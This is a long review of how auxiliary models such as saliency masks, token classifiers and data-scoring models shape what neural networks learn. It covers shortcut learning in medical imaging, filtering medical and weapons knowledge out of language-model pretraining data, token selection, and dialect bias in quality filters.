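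Labels helped less with chest X-rays. In *Saliency Guided Adversarial Training for Learning Generalizable Features*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2022) trained networks to detect COVID-19. Some scans had tags near the border, and heat maps suggested that an ordinary network relied on them. Saliency guided training alone "still can not eliminate the shortcut features", they write. A tag that predicts the diagnosis has a high gradient, so the mask keeps it. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is equal to guessing. The average AUC over scans from familiar and new sources was 0.78 for ordinary training, 0.79 for saliency guided training, and 0.81 for saliency guided training that also added small, deliberately misleading changes to the images.

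Their masks were also flawed because Li and colleagues ranked pixels by signed gradient, which removed those with the most negative values first. These pixels may hold real evidence against the diagnosis, since a strongly negative gradient means that brightening the pixel would lower the score.

Ma and colleagues' table has the most direct comparison of self-generated and external masks. On mammograms, the network's own Grad-CAM map gave a shortcut share of 56.8%, about the same as random patches and well above the 38.3% for the best gaze predictor. On scenes, it reduced the share slightly but also lowered accuracy. The mammogram test was small, but the result fits the idea that a network's own map tends to preserve its existing shortcuts.

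A related loop occurs in self-training, where a model learns from its own predictions on unlabelled data. *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift* (2020) includes a simple case in which the model initially gives the real feature no weight. Training rewards confident predictions, and the model can become more confident by increasing the spurious feature's weight.

*MaskTune* (2022) instead hides the pixels that a fully trained network relied on most, then trains the network further so that it has to use others. This can break the network's dependence on a shortcut, but it hides the first features the network found whether or not they are spurious.

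### Do the maps show what a network uses?

Self-generated masks depend on the saliency map reflecting the network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, and checked whether the map changed. They also trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. A map that stays the same in these tests can't explain what the network learned.

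Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as they move back through the network, failed because its maps barely changed when the weights were randomized. The maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without a trained model. They still looked convincing because people usually expect to see an outline of the main object.

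Saliency-guided Q-networks and the method of Sun and colleagues both use guided backpropagation. If guided backpropagation mostly finds edges, their masks would keep the robot's outline against a plain training background, whatever the network had learned. That could help explain why bad early maps did so little harm. It would also make the masks less useful in a cluttered scene, where irrelevant objects have edges too. However, Bertoin and colleagues show that guided backpropagation gives clearly different maps for differently trained networks on the same image, which a pure edge detector couldn't do.

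*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argues that the original tests depended too much on the choice of images. A handwritten digit is the only object in its picture, so a trained and an untrained network might both highlight it. Yona and Greenfeld built tasks with two objects, only one of which determined the label. In one task, for example, the network had to name an espresso shown beside a baboon. Guided backpropagation highlighted both pictures for an untrained network but only the espresso for the trained one, so it passed. Plain gradients also passed, and Yona and Greenfeld conclude that such checks may be too weak to choose between methods.

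*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) also argues that a method can fail the tests for reasons other than ignoring the network's weights. The tests remain in use, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the weight test to a new type of vision transformer. Passing this test shows only that a map depends on the network. To work as a mask, the map must also give low scores to the pixels that the task doesn't require.

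Even an accurate saliency map covers only the image the network is given. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a network learned to recognise sheep by a coloured patch added to the training pictures, then mistook a sheep without the patch for a cow. The patch wasn't in the test image, so a map of that image couldn't reveal the cause, but a map of an influential training image did.

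### Classifiers that succeed with the lungs hidden

Medical images allow a more direct test because doctors know roughly where the evidence should be. In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) used lung outlines drawn by a segmentation model, which labels the pixels belonging to each part of an image. They used four-fifths of a set of 93,203 chest X-rays to train networks to detect five conditions. They trained each network on either full images, images with the lungs blanked, or images with everything but the lungs blanked.

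Networks trained and tested on X-rays without the lungs still did well. Even when a rectangle around the lungs was blank, the AUC for pneumonia was at least 0.74. A simple model given only the patient's birth year, sex and the X-ray projection reached 0.60. For all five conditions, networks trained on full images did better on images without lungs than on images with only the lungs, where their results for three conditions were close to guessing or worse.

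Some of the evidence outside the lungs is legitimate. An enlarged heart, one of the five conditions, lies largely outside the lung outlines, and fluid around the lungs may extend beyond them. A lung mask meant to remove shortcuts would also remove this evidence. The outline of the blanked area also reveals the shape of the lungs, so Sourget and colleagues tested rectangles too. But these explanations don't seem sufficient for pneumonia. As the researchers enlarged the blanked area, the AUC for pneumonia stayed above chance until the whole image was blank.

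The same experiment gave a different result for glaucoma, an eye disease that doctors diagnose from the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. Experts had outlined the disc by hand. Networks trained and tested with the disc blanked out had an AUC of 0.58, which fell to 0.44 with a rectangle around the disc blanked out. With only the disc visible, the AUC was 0.78, compared with 0.68 for full images. Removing everything else helped, probably because the disc holds most of the relevant evidence and the dataset had only 1,345 images from which to learn what to ignore.

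For the chest X-rays, Sourget and colleagues followed the mask provider's advice and discarded images whose lung outlines had an estimated quality score of 0.7 or less. This avoids training on bad masks, but it could also hide a type of image on which the segmentation model consistently fails. Severe disease can make the edge of a lung hard to see, so the discarded images may include those of some of the sickest patients.

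## A classifier marks the words a language model will not learn from

Developers of language models sometimes remove text because it would teach the model something they don't want it to know, such as how to make a biological weapon, whereas a lung mask should remove only evidence that has no bearing on the diagnosis. Such knowledge is hard to remove once a model has learned it. Training the model to refuse leaves the knowledge in place, and people can often get at it with a clever prompt or a little further training.

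Rathi and Radford tried to keep unwanted knowledge out of their models from the start. Their models were too small to show dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a stand-in and tried to remove it while keeping the closely related subject of biology. The auxiliary model is a classifier that marks individual tokens, which are words or pieces of words, for the language model to ignore. It can err by missing medical tokens, which the language model then learns from, or by marking harmless ones. If the subject were weapons, missed tokens would be the greater worry.

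### How the classifier learned what counts as medical

Ordinary text doesn't come with a medical label on each word, so Rathi and Radford derived labels from Gemma 2, a language model with 9 billion parameters. For every token it processes, Gemma 2 produces long lists of numbers called activations. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to rewrite such a list as a combination of only a few features. As a result, many features respond mainly to one recognisable subject, such as pharmaceutical research.

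The autoencoder had about 16,000 features. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a description of each, and Claude Sonnet 4 sorted the descriptions into medical and non-medical. After discarding features whose descriptions fitted poorly, Rathi and Radford had 600 medical ones. They labelled a token medical if at least two of these features were four or more standard deviations above their average activation. They then extended the label to any neighbouring token on which at least one medical feature was active, and repeated this until no more tokens were added, so the procedure can mark the whole phrase "insert the catheter" and not just the last word. They chose the cut-offs mostly by inspecting the results.

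Running Gemma 2 over all the training text would have taken too much compute, so they used it to label a sample and trained a classifier that needs much less compute. The training set had 8.2 million tokens, half of them medical. The classifier combines two small language models, one reading the text forwards and the other backwards, because the words that determine the meaning of "virus" may come after it. A linear formula turns the two models' activations into a probability that the token is medical. The final version, with 224 million parameters, had an F1 score of 0.894 on web documents, compared with 0.812 for ModernBERT-large, a bigger general-purpose model.

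### Masking the loss or hiding the word

Rathi and Radford compared two ways of using the marks. With loss masking, the model can still use the marked tokens as context for predicting the next unmarked word, so it may learn something about them indirectly. Removal also replaces each marked token with a placeholder, so the model never receives the medical words but has to learn from incomplete sentences. For comparison, they trained models on text from which a similar classifier had deleted whole documents.

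The trained models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. Rathi and Radford calculated how much computing an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as a filtered one. For the largest models, an unfiltered model would need less than one seven-thousandth of the computing used with token removal, a more than 7,000-fold slowdown. Document filtering gave a roughly 30-fold slowdown. Both slowdowns were smaller for smaller models.

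These numbers can be converted to model sizes because larger models also trained on proportionally more text, so training compute grew roughly with the square of the parameter count. By that rule, the largest model with token removal predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 22 million parameters, and the largest with document filtering did about as well as one with 330 million. Since 22 million is below the smallest size in the comparison, the figure of 7,000 may depend on extrapolation.

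Document filtering does worse because medical words are widely scattered. According to the token classifier, only about 23% of the documents contained no medical tokens. The document classifier marked 18% of documents as medical, but only half the tokens in those were medical by the Gemma-derived labels. Document filtering therefore removed a lot of non-medical text and still left medical sentences in the documents it kept.

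On two medical exams, the largest filtered models scored close to chance. Token filtering lowered biology scores slightly and had no noticeable effect on other subjects. The damage was obvious in open-ended answers. When asked how adults get botulism, a loss-masked model listed bullying, peer pressure and social media. Token removal was also harder to undo than RMU, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal representation of an unwanted subject. In the largest model, undoing token removal took 13 times as much medical text as undoing RMU.

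A model that has never learned medicine can still be trained to refuse medical questions. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The model with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary questions. The document-filtered model refused both kinds at similar rates. Rathi and Radford suggest that a model can easily separate words it has trained on from words it hasn't. However, small models trained with token filtering were much worse than unfiltered ones at the finer task of distinguishing neurology from infectious disease.

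### Random errors and blind spots

If precision and recall were equal, an F1 score of 0.894 would mean that the classifier missed about 106 of every 1,000 medical tokens and wrongly marked about as many harmless ones. Its overall error rate was about 11%, measured against the Gemma-derived labels, which also contain mistakes.

To find out how much errors matter, Rathi and Radford flipped some of the classifier's marks at random and trained models of up to 521 million parameters on the result. If r is the share of marks flipped, the new error rate is:

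error = 0.11 × (1 − r) + 0.89 × r = 0.11 + 0.78r

The first term counts wrong marks that stay wrong, and the second counts right marks that the flip makes wrong. Flipping 5% of the marks raises the error rate from 11% to about 15%. The first extra errors made filtering much less effective, and further errors had smaller and smaller effects.

Random flips spread mistakes evenly over every subject, but a classifier's own mistakes are unlikely to be so even. Suppose tropical diseases make up 5% of medical text. If random errors release 5% of medical tokens, the model trains on scattered words about every disease, without a full account of any. A classifier that misses all the text on tropical diseases makes the same number of errors, but the model can learn that whole subject as well as it would without a filter. The average loss on medical text might barely drop, because the other 95% would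 still be hard to predict. Random flips could even lower that average more, since they let through a little of everything.

The same kind of error can exclude harmless text. If the classifier mislabels one branch of biology as medicine, the language model may not learn from any passage on that branch.

Rathi and Radford compensate for a poor classifier by lowering its threshold, so that it marks more tokens and misses fewer medical ones. An invented example shows why this can work. Out of 1,000 tokens, 200 are medical. At the original threshold, the classifier marks 180 medical tokens and 20 harmless ones, leaving 20 medical and 780 harmless. At a lower threshold, it marks 198 medical tokens and 302 harmless ones, leaving 2 medical and 498 harmless. Lowering the threshold therefore reduces the medical text left in the training data by nine tenths and the harmless text by just over a third.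 A large enough model can learn most of what it needs from the remaining text.

In the experiments, lower thresholds gave a better trade-off between medical and other abilities as models grew, although every model lost some general performance. The method depends on the missed tokens having scores near the threshold. If the classifier gives tokens about tropical diseases very low medical scores, a moderately lower threshold won't catch them.

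Wrong marks can do more harm when training does more than filter out the marked text. *DETER* (2026) adds a step called suppression to token filtering, which moves the model's weights in the direction opposite to learning the marked text. A harmless passage marked by mistake may then be both left out of the ordinary training data and suppressed. Suppressing individual tokens protected less well against later retraining than suppressing whole documents, and *DETER* gives noise in the token marks as a possible reason.

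### Can a classifier outgrow its labels?

In another experiment, Rathi and Radford used more realistic mistakes. They trained weak classifiers built on a 13-million-parameter model, then used their labels to train the 224-million-parameter version. A small classifier's errors tend to follow a pattern because they come from distinctions it has failed to learn. The larger classifier still scored higher than the weak one that had labelled its data when both classified tokens, but it scored lower when they classified whole documents.

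Token classifiers could also learn from very coarse labels. When Claude Sonnet 4 labelled whole sentences or documents and every token inherited the label, the resulting classifiers were only slightly worse. A plausible reason is that a word such as "the" appears in both medical and non-medical documents, so the classifier can learn that it is poor evidence of either.

These results suggest that a stronger classifier can correct some systematic errors in its labels. But the weak classifiers had learned from the Gemma-derived labels, and the test used the same labels as its correct answers. If no feature in the autoencoder responds to some part of medicine, both classifiers will probably miss it, and the test will count the omission as correct. Rathi and Radford also point out that the models that supplied their labels were far more capable than the ones they trained. A developer filtering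 data for a leading model wouldn't have that advantage.

### Medical knowledge and medical ability

Even a perfectly accurate classifier might not mark the right text. It detects tokens that express medical knowledge, but the aim is to remove tokens that improve medical ability, and Rathi and Radford note that these can differ. A chapter on animal physiology or a discussion of clinical statistics might help a model with medicine without counting as medical. Rathi and Radford mention that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some basic French from the occasional French phrases in its English training documents. A better filter might directly estimate each token's effect on the unwanted ability, using methods that trace a model's behaviour back to its training data.

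The filtered models' poor exam results suggest that the two kinds of text overlap a good deal. The slowdown of 7,000 is less independent evidence, because Rathi and Radford prepared the texts behind it using the same autoencoder procedure that had produced the filter's labels. They started with articles from PubMed for medicine, bioRxiv for biology, and arXiv and PhilPapers for other subjects. Claude Sonnet 4 removed documents that didn't belong, and then the autoencoder procedure removed individual tokens that didn't belong.

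Suppose the procedure fails to recognise drug doses as medical. The classifier learns to leave them in the training data, so the model can learn them. The cleaning step then deletes doses from the medical test text as unrelated, so the measured loss doesn't include them. The opposite mistake is also hidden. If the procedure treats some cell biology as medical, the model doesn't learn it, and the cleaning step deletes it from the biology test. Both errors make the filter look more precise than it is, which can happen whenever a filter and its test share an error.

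The exams didn't go through this cleaning, so they are a useful check, and they show a slight loss in biology. But they aren't fully independent either, because Rathi and Radford based their definition of medicine mostly on the topics in the medical exams. That definition includes virology and neurology but leaves out psychiatry, epidemiology and pregnancy. A model could therefore remain competent in the three omitted areas even if the filter worked as intended.

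### Filtering text about weapons

Two projects from August 2025 applied document filtering closer to its intended use. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's work on filtering out text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The filter lowered the model's accuracy on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so the filter removed about a third of the model's advantage over chance. At the same threshold, scores on tests of harmless abilities did not drop significantly.

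The most accurate classifier in Chen and colleagues' preliminary tests did not make a good filter. They had no labelled documents, so they generated some by having language models answer harmless and hazardous science questions. On these documents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, working from written instructions, had the highest F1 score, 0.96, and a much smaller model trained for the task scored 0.94. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too expensive to run over the whole corpus, so they tried it in a two-step filter with the smaller model. Accuracy on the hazardous questions rose slightly instead of falling. The smaller model worked better alone, and they suspect that real web documents differ too much from the synthetic ones. Rathi and Radford, who tested their classifiers on documents from the corpus they were filtering, found instead that classifiers with higher F1 scores made better filters.

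O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters and focused on biological threats. They used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 documents, then searched the training data for those terms. Their strictest filter removed every document containing at least two of them, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main training phase. A less strict version used a classifier to recheck such documents during the last phase of training.

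The filtered models scored around chance on one version of the hazardous-knowledge test, with no observed loss in unrelated abilities. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of threat-related text, whereas earlier safeguards usually failed within a few hundred steps.

The key terms came from a document collection published with the WMDP test, and that collection was also the retraining text. A dangerous topic that WMDP's creators overlooked could pass through the filter and never appear in a test question. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that they used WMDP as their target and didn't attempt to define which knowledge is unacceptable.

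O'Brien and colleagues also found that the filtered models did well when a prompt included a passage containing the answer, so the models could still use hazardous information that they hadn't stored. Studies of filtering out toxic text have found that the filtered models are sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a few documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can pick up almost anywhere.

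### Confining the knowledge to a removable part

Classifiers that take little compute make many mistakes across a training corpus. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, note that the classifier from *Deep Ignorance* is right about only 44% of the documents it flags when set to catch 98% of the hazardous ones. With such imperfect marks, they favour letting the model learn from the marked text but confining what it learns to a part of the network that developers can delete.

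The idea comes from *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024). Each training example produces a gradient for every weight, and that gradient determines how training adjusts the weight. Gradient routing blocks or reduces some of these adjustments depending on how the example is marked. In one experiment, the researchers trained a small model on children's stories and tried to remove its knowledge of stories that mention forests or trees. They added extra neurons, directed what the model learned from the marked stories into them, and deleted them after training. A few more training steps on the other stories repaired some of the damage from the deletion.

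The researchers then left some of the forest stories unmarked. Data filtering lets the model learn from unmarked stories as usual. Gradient routing removed more of the unwanted ability than filtering whenever the marks were incomplete, even after they retrained the model on 64 forest stories. But it also led to a higher loss on all other stories, which grew with the amount of text routed.

Cloud and colleagues propose an explanation they call absorption. Training on the marked stories builds features for forests in the extra neurons. Those neurons are also active when the model processes an unmarked forest story, and they already help to predict it. This leaves less error to push the rest of the network toward learning the same thing. Results from a rival method support this account. Its special module operated only on marked stories, so it couldn't help with unmarked ones, and deleting it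 removed the ability to predict forest stories only when every forest story had a mark.

Shilov and colleagues developed a variant called selective gradient masking. Text marked for removal updates only a small set of dedicated weights. Text confidently labeled harmless passes through the network with those weights set to zero, so the model learns to work without them. All other text trains the whole network as usual. After training, the dedicated weights are permanently set to zero.

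They tested it on a model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted knowledge. When 20% of the Spanish text was unmarked, the model processed 144 million Spanish tokens with no restriction. After deletion, it predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so by this measure about 0.7% of the exposure had leaked into the rest of the network. With filtering, the figure would be 100% by definition. Leakage stayed at or below 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unmarked, and it was lower in larger models, although the largest had only 64 million parameters.

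Shilov and colleagues also varied both kinds of error together, marking some English text as Spanish and leaving some Spanish text unmarked. Their method removed more Spanish than filtering did in most settings where the classifier missed some Spanish text, but filtering removed at least as much when the classifier caught all of it. Their method usually gave a higher loss on English than filtering did, though the gap narrowed as the marking became less accurate.

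These experiments share a weakness with the random flips. The unmarked Spanish stories closely resemble the marked ones, so the dedicated weights are well suited to absorbing them. Text in a classifier's real blind spot would differ from the text it recognises, so the dedicated weights might absorb it less well.

Two other tests come closer to that situation. Cloud and colleagues marked only 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", in a model with 700 million parameters. After deleting the dedicated region, they repaired the model with ordinary text and retrained it briefly on two biology documents. Its loss on other threat-related biology text was still 0.182 higher than before the deletion, compared with 0.032 for ordinary text. Excluding the 20 tokens from the measurement lowered the first figure only to 0.171, so the routing had also affected related words that nobody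 had marked.

The second test used English Wikipedia, with biology as the unwanted subject. A classifier gave each article a single topic, so it systematically missed the biology in articles on medicine or chemistry. Shilov and colleagues compared their method with a weak filter, which removed only biology articles, and a strict one, which also removed medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. The table shows how much less computing, in percent, an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss. Higher figures are better for biology and worse for everything else.

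| Method | Biology | Related subjects | General subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95 | 7 | −10 |
| Strict filter | 96 | 67 | −15 |
| Selective gradient masking | 99 | 38 | 5 |

The negative figures arise because the filtered models used the freed computing to train on more general text. Selective gradient masking removed the most biology and kept much more of the related subjects than the strict filter, but it was the only method that made general learning less efficient. The biology figure comes from articles that the same topic classifier had labelled as biology, so it doesn't directly measure how much the model learned from biology in other articles, where the classifier's marks were incomplete.

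## Scoring models pick which text is worth learning

Developers filter text to keep out dangerous subjects, and also to train on the passages that improve the model most. An auxiliary model scores each token or document, and the trained model learns only from those with high scores. A low score may mean that the text is worthless, or only that the auxiliary model has learned little about it.

### Selection by excess loss

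*Rho-1* (2024) describes a way of scoring single tokens. A reference model first trains on a small set of carefully chosen text and is then frozen. A model's loss on a token is −log of the probability it gave that token, so surprising tokens have high losses. The score compares two losses:

excess loss = loss of the trained model − loss of the reference model

At each step, the procedure ranks the tokens in a batch by excess loss and trains on the top k%. It masks the loss on the rest but keeps them as context. A high excess loss suggests that the reference model has learned something the trained model hasn't, and therefore that the token can be learned. The selection changes during training because the trained model's losses change.

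This invented example has four tokens and a k of 50%:

| Token | Trained model's loss | Reference's loss | Excess loss | Used in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result of an algebra step | 3.0 | 0.6 | 2.4 | Yes |
| Technical term | 2.0 | 1.1 | 0.9 | Yes |
| Stray tracking code | 8.0 | 7.9 | 0.1 | No |
| Year an obscure mathematician died | 6.5 | 6.6 | −0.1 | No |

The trained model gave the algebra result a probability of 5% and the reference gave it 55%, so that token ranks first. Both models gave the correct year a probability of about 0.1%. The trained model has more to learn from the year than from the algebra, but the year scores low, like the tracking code, because the reference predicts both poorly. If the text chosen to train the reference had mentioned the year, the reference's loss might have been 0.5, and the year would have ranked first with an excess loss of 6.0.

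Many tokens remain hard to predict after training. The Rho-1 researchers trained a small model on mathematical web pages in the ordinary way and tracked its loss on about 320,000 tokens. The loss stayed low on 51% of them, fell on 26%, rose on 12% and stayed high on 11%. The researchers think the tokens whose loss stayed high are probably unpredictable by nature. Many of them may be, but the loss could also stay high on a true fact that appears only once or twice in the training text.

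In the main experiments, two existing models were trained further on about 15 billion tokens of mathematical web text. The model with 1.1 billion parameters used 60% of the tokens, and the one with 7 billion used 70%. The reference models had been trained on 0.5 billion tokens of synthetic and hand-picked mathematics. Average accuracy on nine tests was 38.1% for the smaller model, compared with 21.6% after ordinary training, and 66.2% for the larger one, compared with 55.8%. When the reference model had been trained only on the same web text, the smaller model gained at most 3.3 points on a similar set of tests. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from the hand-picked data, which influenced the trained model only through the scores.

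The researchers also found that lower loss on the skipped tokens correlated with lower accuracy on two mathematics tests, and concluded that a model needn't learn every token. These tests give little evidence about whether the skipped tokens were useful for anything besides mathematics.

### Choosing passages that resemble a target

*CoLoR-Filter* (Brandfonbrener, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses two small auxiliary models to score whole passages before the main model is trained. The first trains on general web text, and the second is a copy of the first that trains further on a sample of the target text, such as books. The method keeps the passages whose loss falls most, or rises least, from the first model to the second.

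The rule comes from asking which subset S of the web text would make the target data D most probable to a model trained on S. By Bayes' rule:

log P(D | S) = log P(S | D) − log P(S) + log P(D)

The last term is the same for every subset, so the best subset is the one whose probability rises most after a model learns from the target. The two auxiliary models estimate the subset's probability before and after that learning.

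To make this practical, Brandfonbrener and colleagues score each passage independently. They acknowledge that the score then no longer rewards variety. A near-copy of a good passage scores as well as the original, and the only passage on a neglected topic scores no higher for being the only one. Removing duplicates beforehand fixes only the first problem.

A 1.2-billion-parameter model trained on the selected text matched one trained on 25 billion randomly chosen tokens. It used 25 times less data when the target was books and 11 times less when the target was a set of eight multiple-choice tests. The auxiliary models had 150 million parameters each. As with Rho-1, these results measure performance on the target used to select the text.

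### Updating the reference model

A frozen reference model keeps its gaps, but updating it has risks. Brandfonbrener and colleagues note that earlier researchers tried updating the equivalent model during selection, found this unstable, and froze the model instead. *Token Cleaning* (Pang, Di and colleagues, 2025) compared a frozen reference with an updated one on 50,000 examples of instructions and answers.

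Both versions started with a reference model trained on the first 10,000 examples. In the frozen version, that reference scored the tokens in the whole dataset, and a fresh copy of the base model trained on the top 60% of them. In the updated version, the reference scored the next 10,000 examples, trained on the tokens it had selected, and then moved on to the next batch, becoming the finished model after the last one. The table gives average scores on seven tests.

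| Tokens used | Llama, 3 billion | Llama, 8 billion | Mistral, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 49.9 | 56.7 | 54.6 |
| Selected by a frozen reference | 52.0 | 58.9 | 55.2 |
| Selected by an updated reference | 53.0 | 59.2 | 55.0 |

The Mistral figure for all tokens is the mean of the seven reported scores. The paper prints an average of 54.1, which doesn't match those scores and makes the gain look twice as large.

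Pang and colleagues explain the difference with a bound on the trained model's error. With probability at least 1 − δ:

error ≤ share of tokens wrongly marked + √(2 log(4/δ) / M)

M is the number of tokens. More data shrinks the second term but not the first, so with a frozen reference model the bound can't fall below the first term. Updating the reference model can lower that limit if the model gets better at marking tokens.

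Repeated rounds can make the reference model's weaknesses worse. If the first round leaves the reference worse than the base model at some kind of text, tokens in that text get low scores, the next reference trains on fewer of them, and it may fall further behind. Pang and colleagues call this "the poor get poorer". Over four rounds, the smaller Llama model improved from 45.5 to 51.1 on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, its score fell each round, from 57.3 to 56.2. The base model had scored 56.3 before this training. The drop of one point is small, but it happened while the average score was rising.

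Another experiment gives stronger evidence that the trained model can inherit a reference's weakness. Pang and colleagues replaced the frozen reference with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a larger model that did much better on MMLU. But on TydiQA, a multilingual question-answering benchmark, the larger model scored only 21.6, compared with 41.2 for the original reference. The model trained on its selections scored 39.2 on TydiQA, compared with 52.6 using the original reference and 49.6 using all tokens. The larger model's low score may partly reflect how it phrases its answers, but training on its selections still gave a worse result than training on all tokens.

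### What quality classifiers reward

Many large training sets rely on classifiers that grade whole documents. For FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages, Llama 3 graded a sample from 0 to 5 for educational value, and a much smaller model learned to imitate the grades. The filter used for GPT-3 learned to distinguish ordinary web pages from Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) extends such filters to other languages and tests them with models of up to 8 billion parameters.

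The grades depend partly on style. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. Average scores rose under all three classifiers they tested, from 1.19 to 1.49 for FineWeb-Edu's. Between 5% and 7% of the rewritten pages reached a passing score of 3 although the originals had scored 2 or less. Some rewrites may have been clearer or less accurate than the originals, so style may not explain every change. But the result suggests that the filter discards some useful information because of how it is written.

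A classifier can also learn an accidental difference between its good and bad examples. In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025), the good examples were shorter than the ordinary web text, and the classifier learned to treat shortness as a sign of quality. Discarding the long documents among the good examples didn't remove this bias, which disappeared only when the researchers also matched the lengths of the ordinary documents.

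### Whose writing the filters remove

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined C4, a large web collection whose makers had removed every page containing a word from a list of "bad" words. The study measured how this filter, a word list rather than a model, affected different dialects. It also found that only 31% of a sample of removed pages were on mainly sexual topics, while others were about medicine, law or politics.

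*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) studied ten filters, most of them models. It used the "about" pages of 10.3 million websites to find out who ran each site and where, then scored another page from the same site. For most of the model-based filters, it removed the lowest-scoring 10% of pages, so a filter whose scores were unrelated to occupation would remove about 10% of the pages from each occupation.

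| Filter | Writing affected | Share removed | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | African American English | 42% | 6.2% of White-aligned English |
| C4's word list | Hispanic-aligned English | 32% | 6.2% of White-aligned English |
| Classifier modelled on GPT-3's | Home inspectors' sites | 33% | 10% of all sites |
| Classifier trained on Wikipedia | Wedding planners' sites | 21% | 10% of all sites |

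Contrary to the expected pattern, *AboutMe* found that nearly all the filters favoured individuals over organisations, even on the same topic, and that a country's wealth was not significantly related to its scores. Topic usually mattered more than location. But pages from people in less prestigious occupations scored slightly lower, and one language detector removed pages linked to Eastern Asia 2.4 times as often as pages linked to Northern Europe. Many of the affected pages mixed English with another language, and others were in English the detector didn't recognise. Lucy and colleagues also cite *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), a study of high-school newspapers in which GPT-3's filter tended to give higher scores to writing from wealthier, more educated and urban areas.

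The dialect figures for C4 need some caution because they depend on another classifier, which was trained on tweets. For *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) asked native speakers of African American English to check C4 pages that this classifier had marked as their dialect. The speakers found features of the dialect in 45% of the pages marked with 50% to 60% confidence, but in only 23% of those marked with at least 90% confidence. Many of the rest were lists of search terms and artists' names. The 42% is therefore a removal rate for pages that the classifier marked, and the rate for the dialect itself could be higher or lower.

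Deas and colleagues also tested 16 newer, model-based filters on web pages, and 13 were more likely to remove African American English than White-aligned English. The dialect classifier marked 0.03% of pages in FineWeb as African American English, but only 0.0009% of pages in FineWeb-Edu, which is drawn from FineWeb. An educational filter would probably remove casual conversation and song lyrics in any dialect, which may explain much of this drop.

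Removing such a page isn't always a loss to the dialect's speakers. The native speakers judged that about a quarter of the remaining dialect pages in C4 reinforced stereotypes, although they rarely agreed on which ones. Some of the pages came from companies imitating the dialect in advertisements.

### Does the trained model do worse on the missing text?

A model might still learn enough from the pages that remain after filtering, so removal rates alone don't show that filtering harms it. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese et al., 2021) trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on versions of C4 from which the documents a toxicity classifier scored as most toxic had been removed. The strictest version kept 22% of the documents. When given 25 attempts at each harmless prompt, the model trained on that version produced at least one output the classifier rated toxic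 for 17% of prompts, compared with 44% for the model trained on all of C4.

But Welbl and colleagues report that reducing toxicity also raised the models' loss on ordinary text, with a disproportionate effect on text by and about marginalised groups. The toxicity scores became less trustworthy too, because human raters disagreed with the classifier's high scores more often after strong filtering.

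*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) traces the problem to the labels. People who don't know African American English often misjudge it as toxic. Many toxic comments also attack minorities, so words such as "gay" and "Muslim" appear unusually often in the toxic examples. A classifier trained on these labels learns to treat the dialect and the words as signs of toxicity.

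"Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices" tested several ways of making GPT-2 less toxic, including further training on comments labelled non-toxic. All the methods that changed the model's predictions hurt its handling of harmless tweets in African American English more than its handling of equivalent tweets in White-aligned English. One method used a toxicity classifier to steer the model as it wrote. This multiplied perplexity (e raised to the average loss, which is higher when a model predicts text less well) by 2.1 on harmless White-aligned tweets and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minorities. These figures measure the effect of steering rather than of training on filtered text, but the classifier's bias has the same source in both cases.

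The evidence on quality filters is weaker. *SLAyiNG* (2025) tests how well a 1-billion-parameter model trained on Dolma, a filtered web collection, predicts queer slang. The model was worse at predicting terms whose example sentences got low scores from Dolma's quality filter, but toxicity scores showed no significant relationship. The filter may have removed sentences the model needed to learn these terms. But unusual sentences could also get low quality scores and be hard to predict even without filtering. Training the same model with and without the filter would separate the two explanations.

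### When the average improves anyway

Developers can reasonably answer that filtered data make better models. In a general-purpose test of *Rho-1*, selecting tokens raised the average score on 15 benchmarks by 6.8 points. Better general skills could also help a model with a dialect it rarely encounters, but we can't tell from the average whether they did, because a small group has almost no weight in it.

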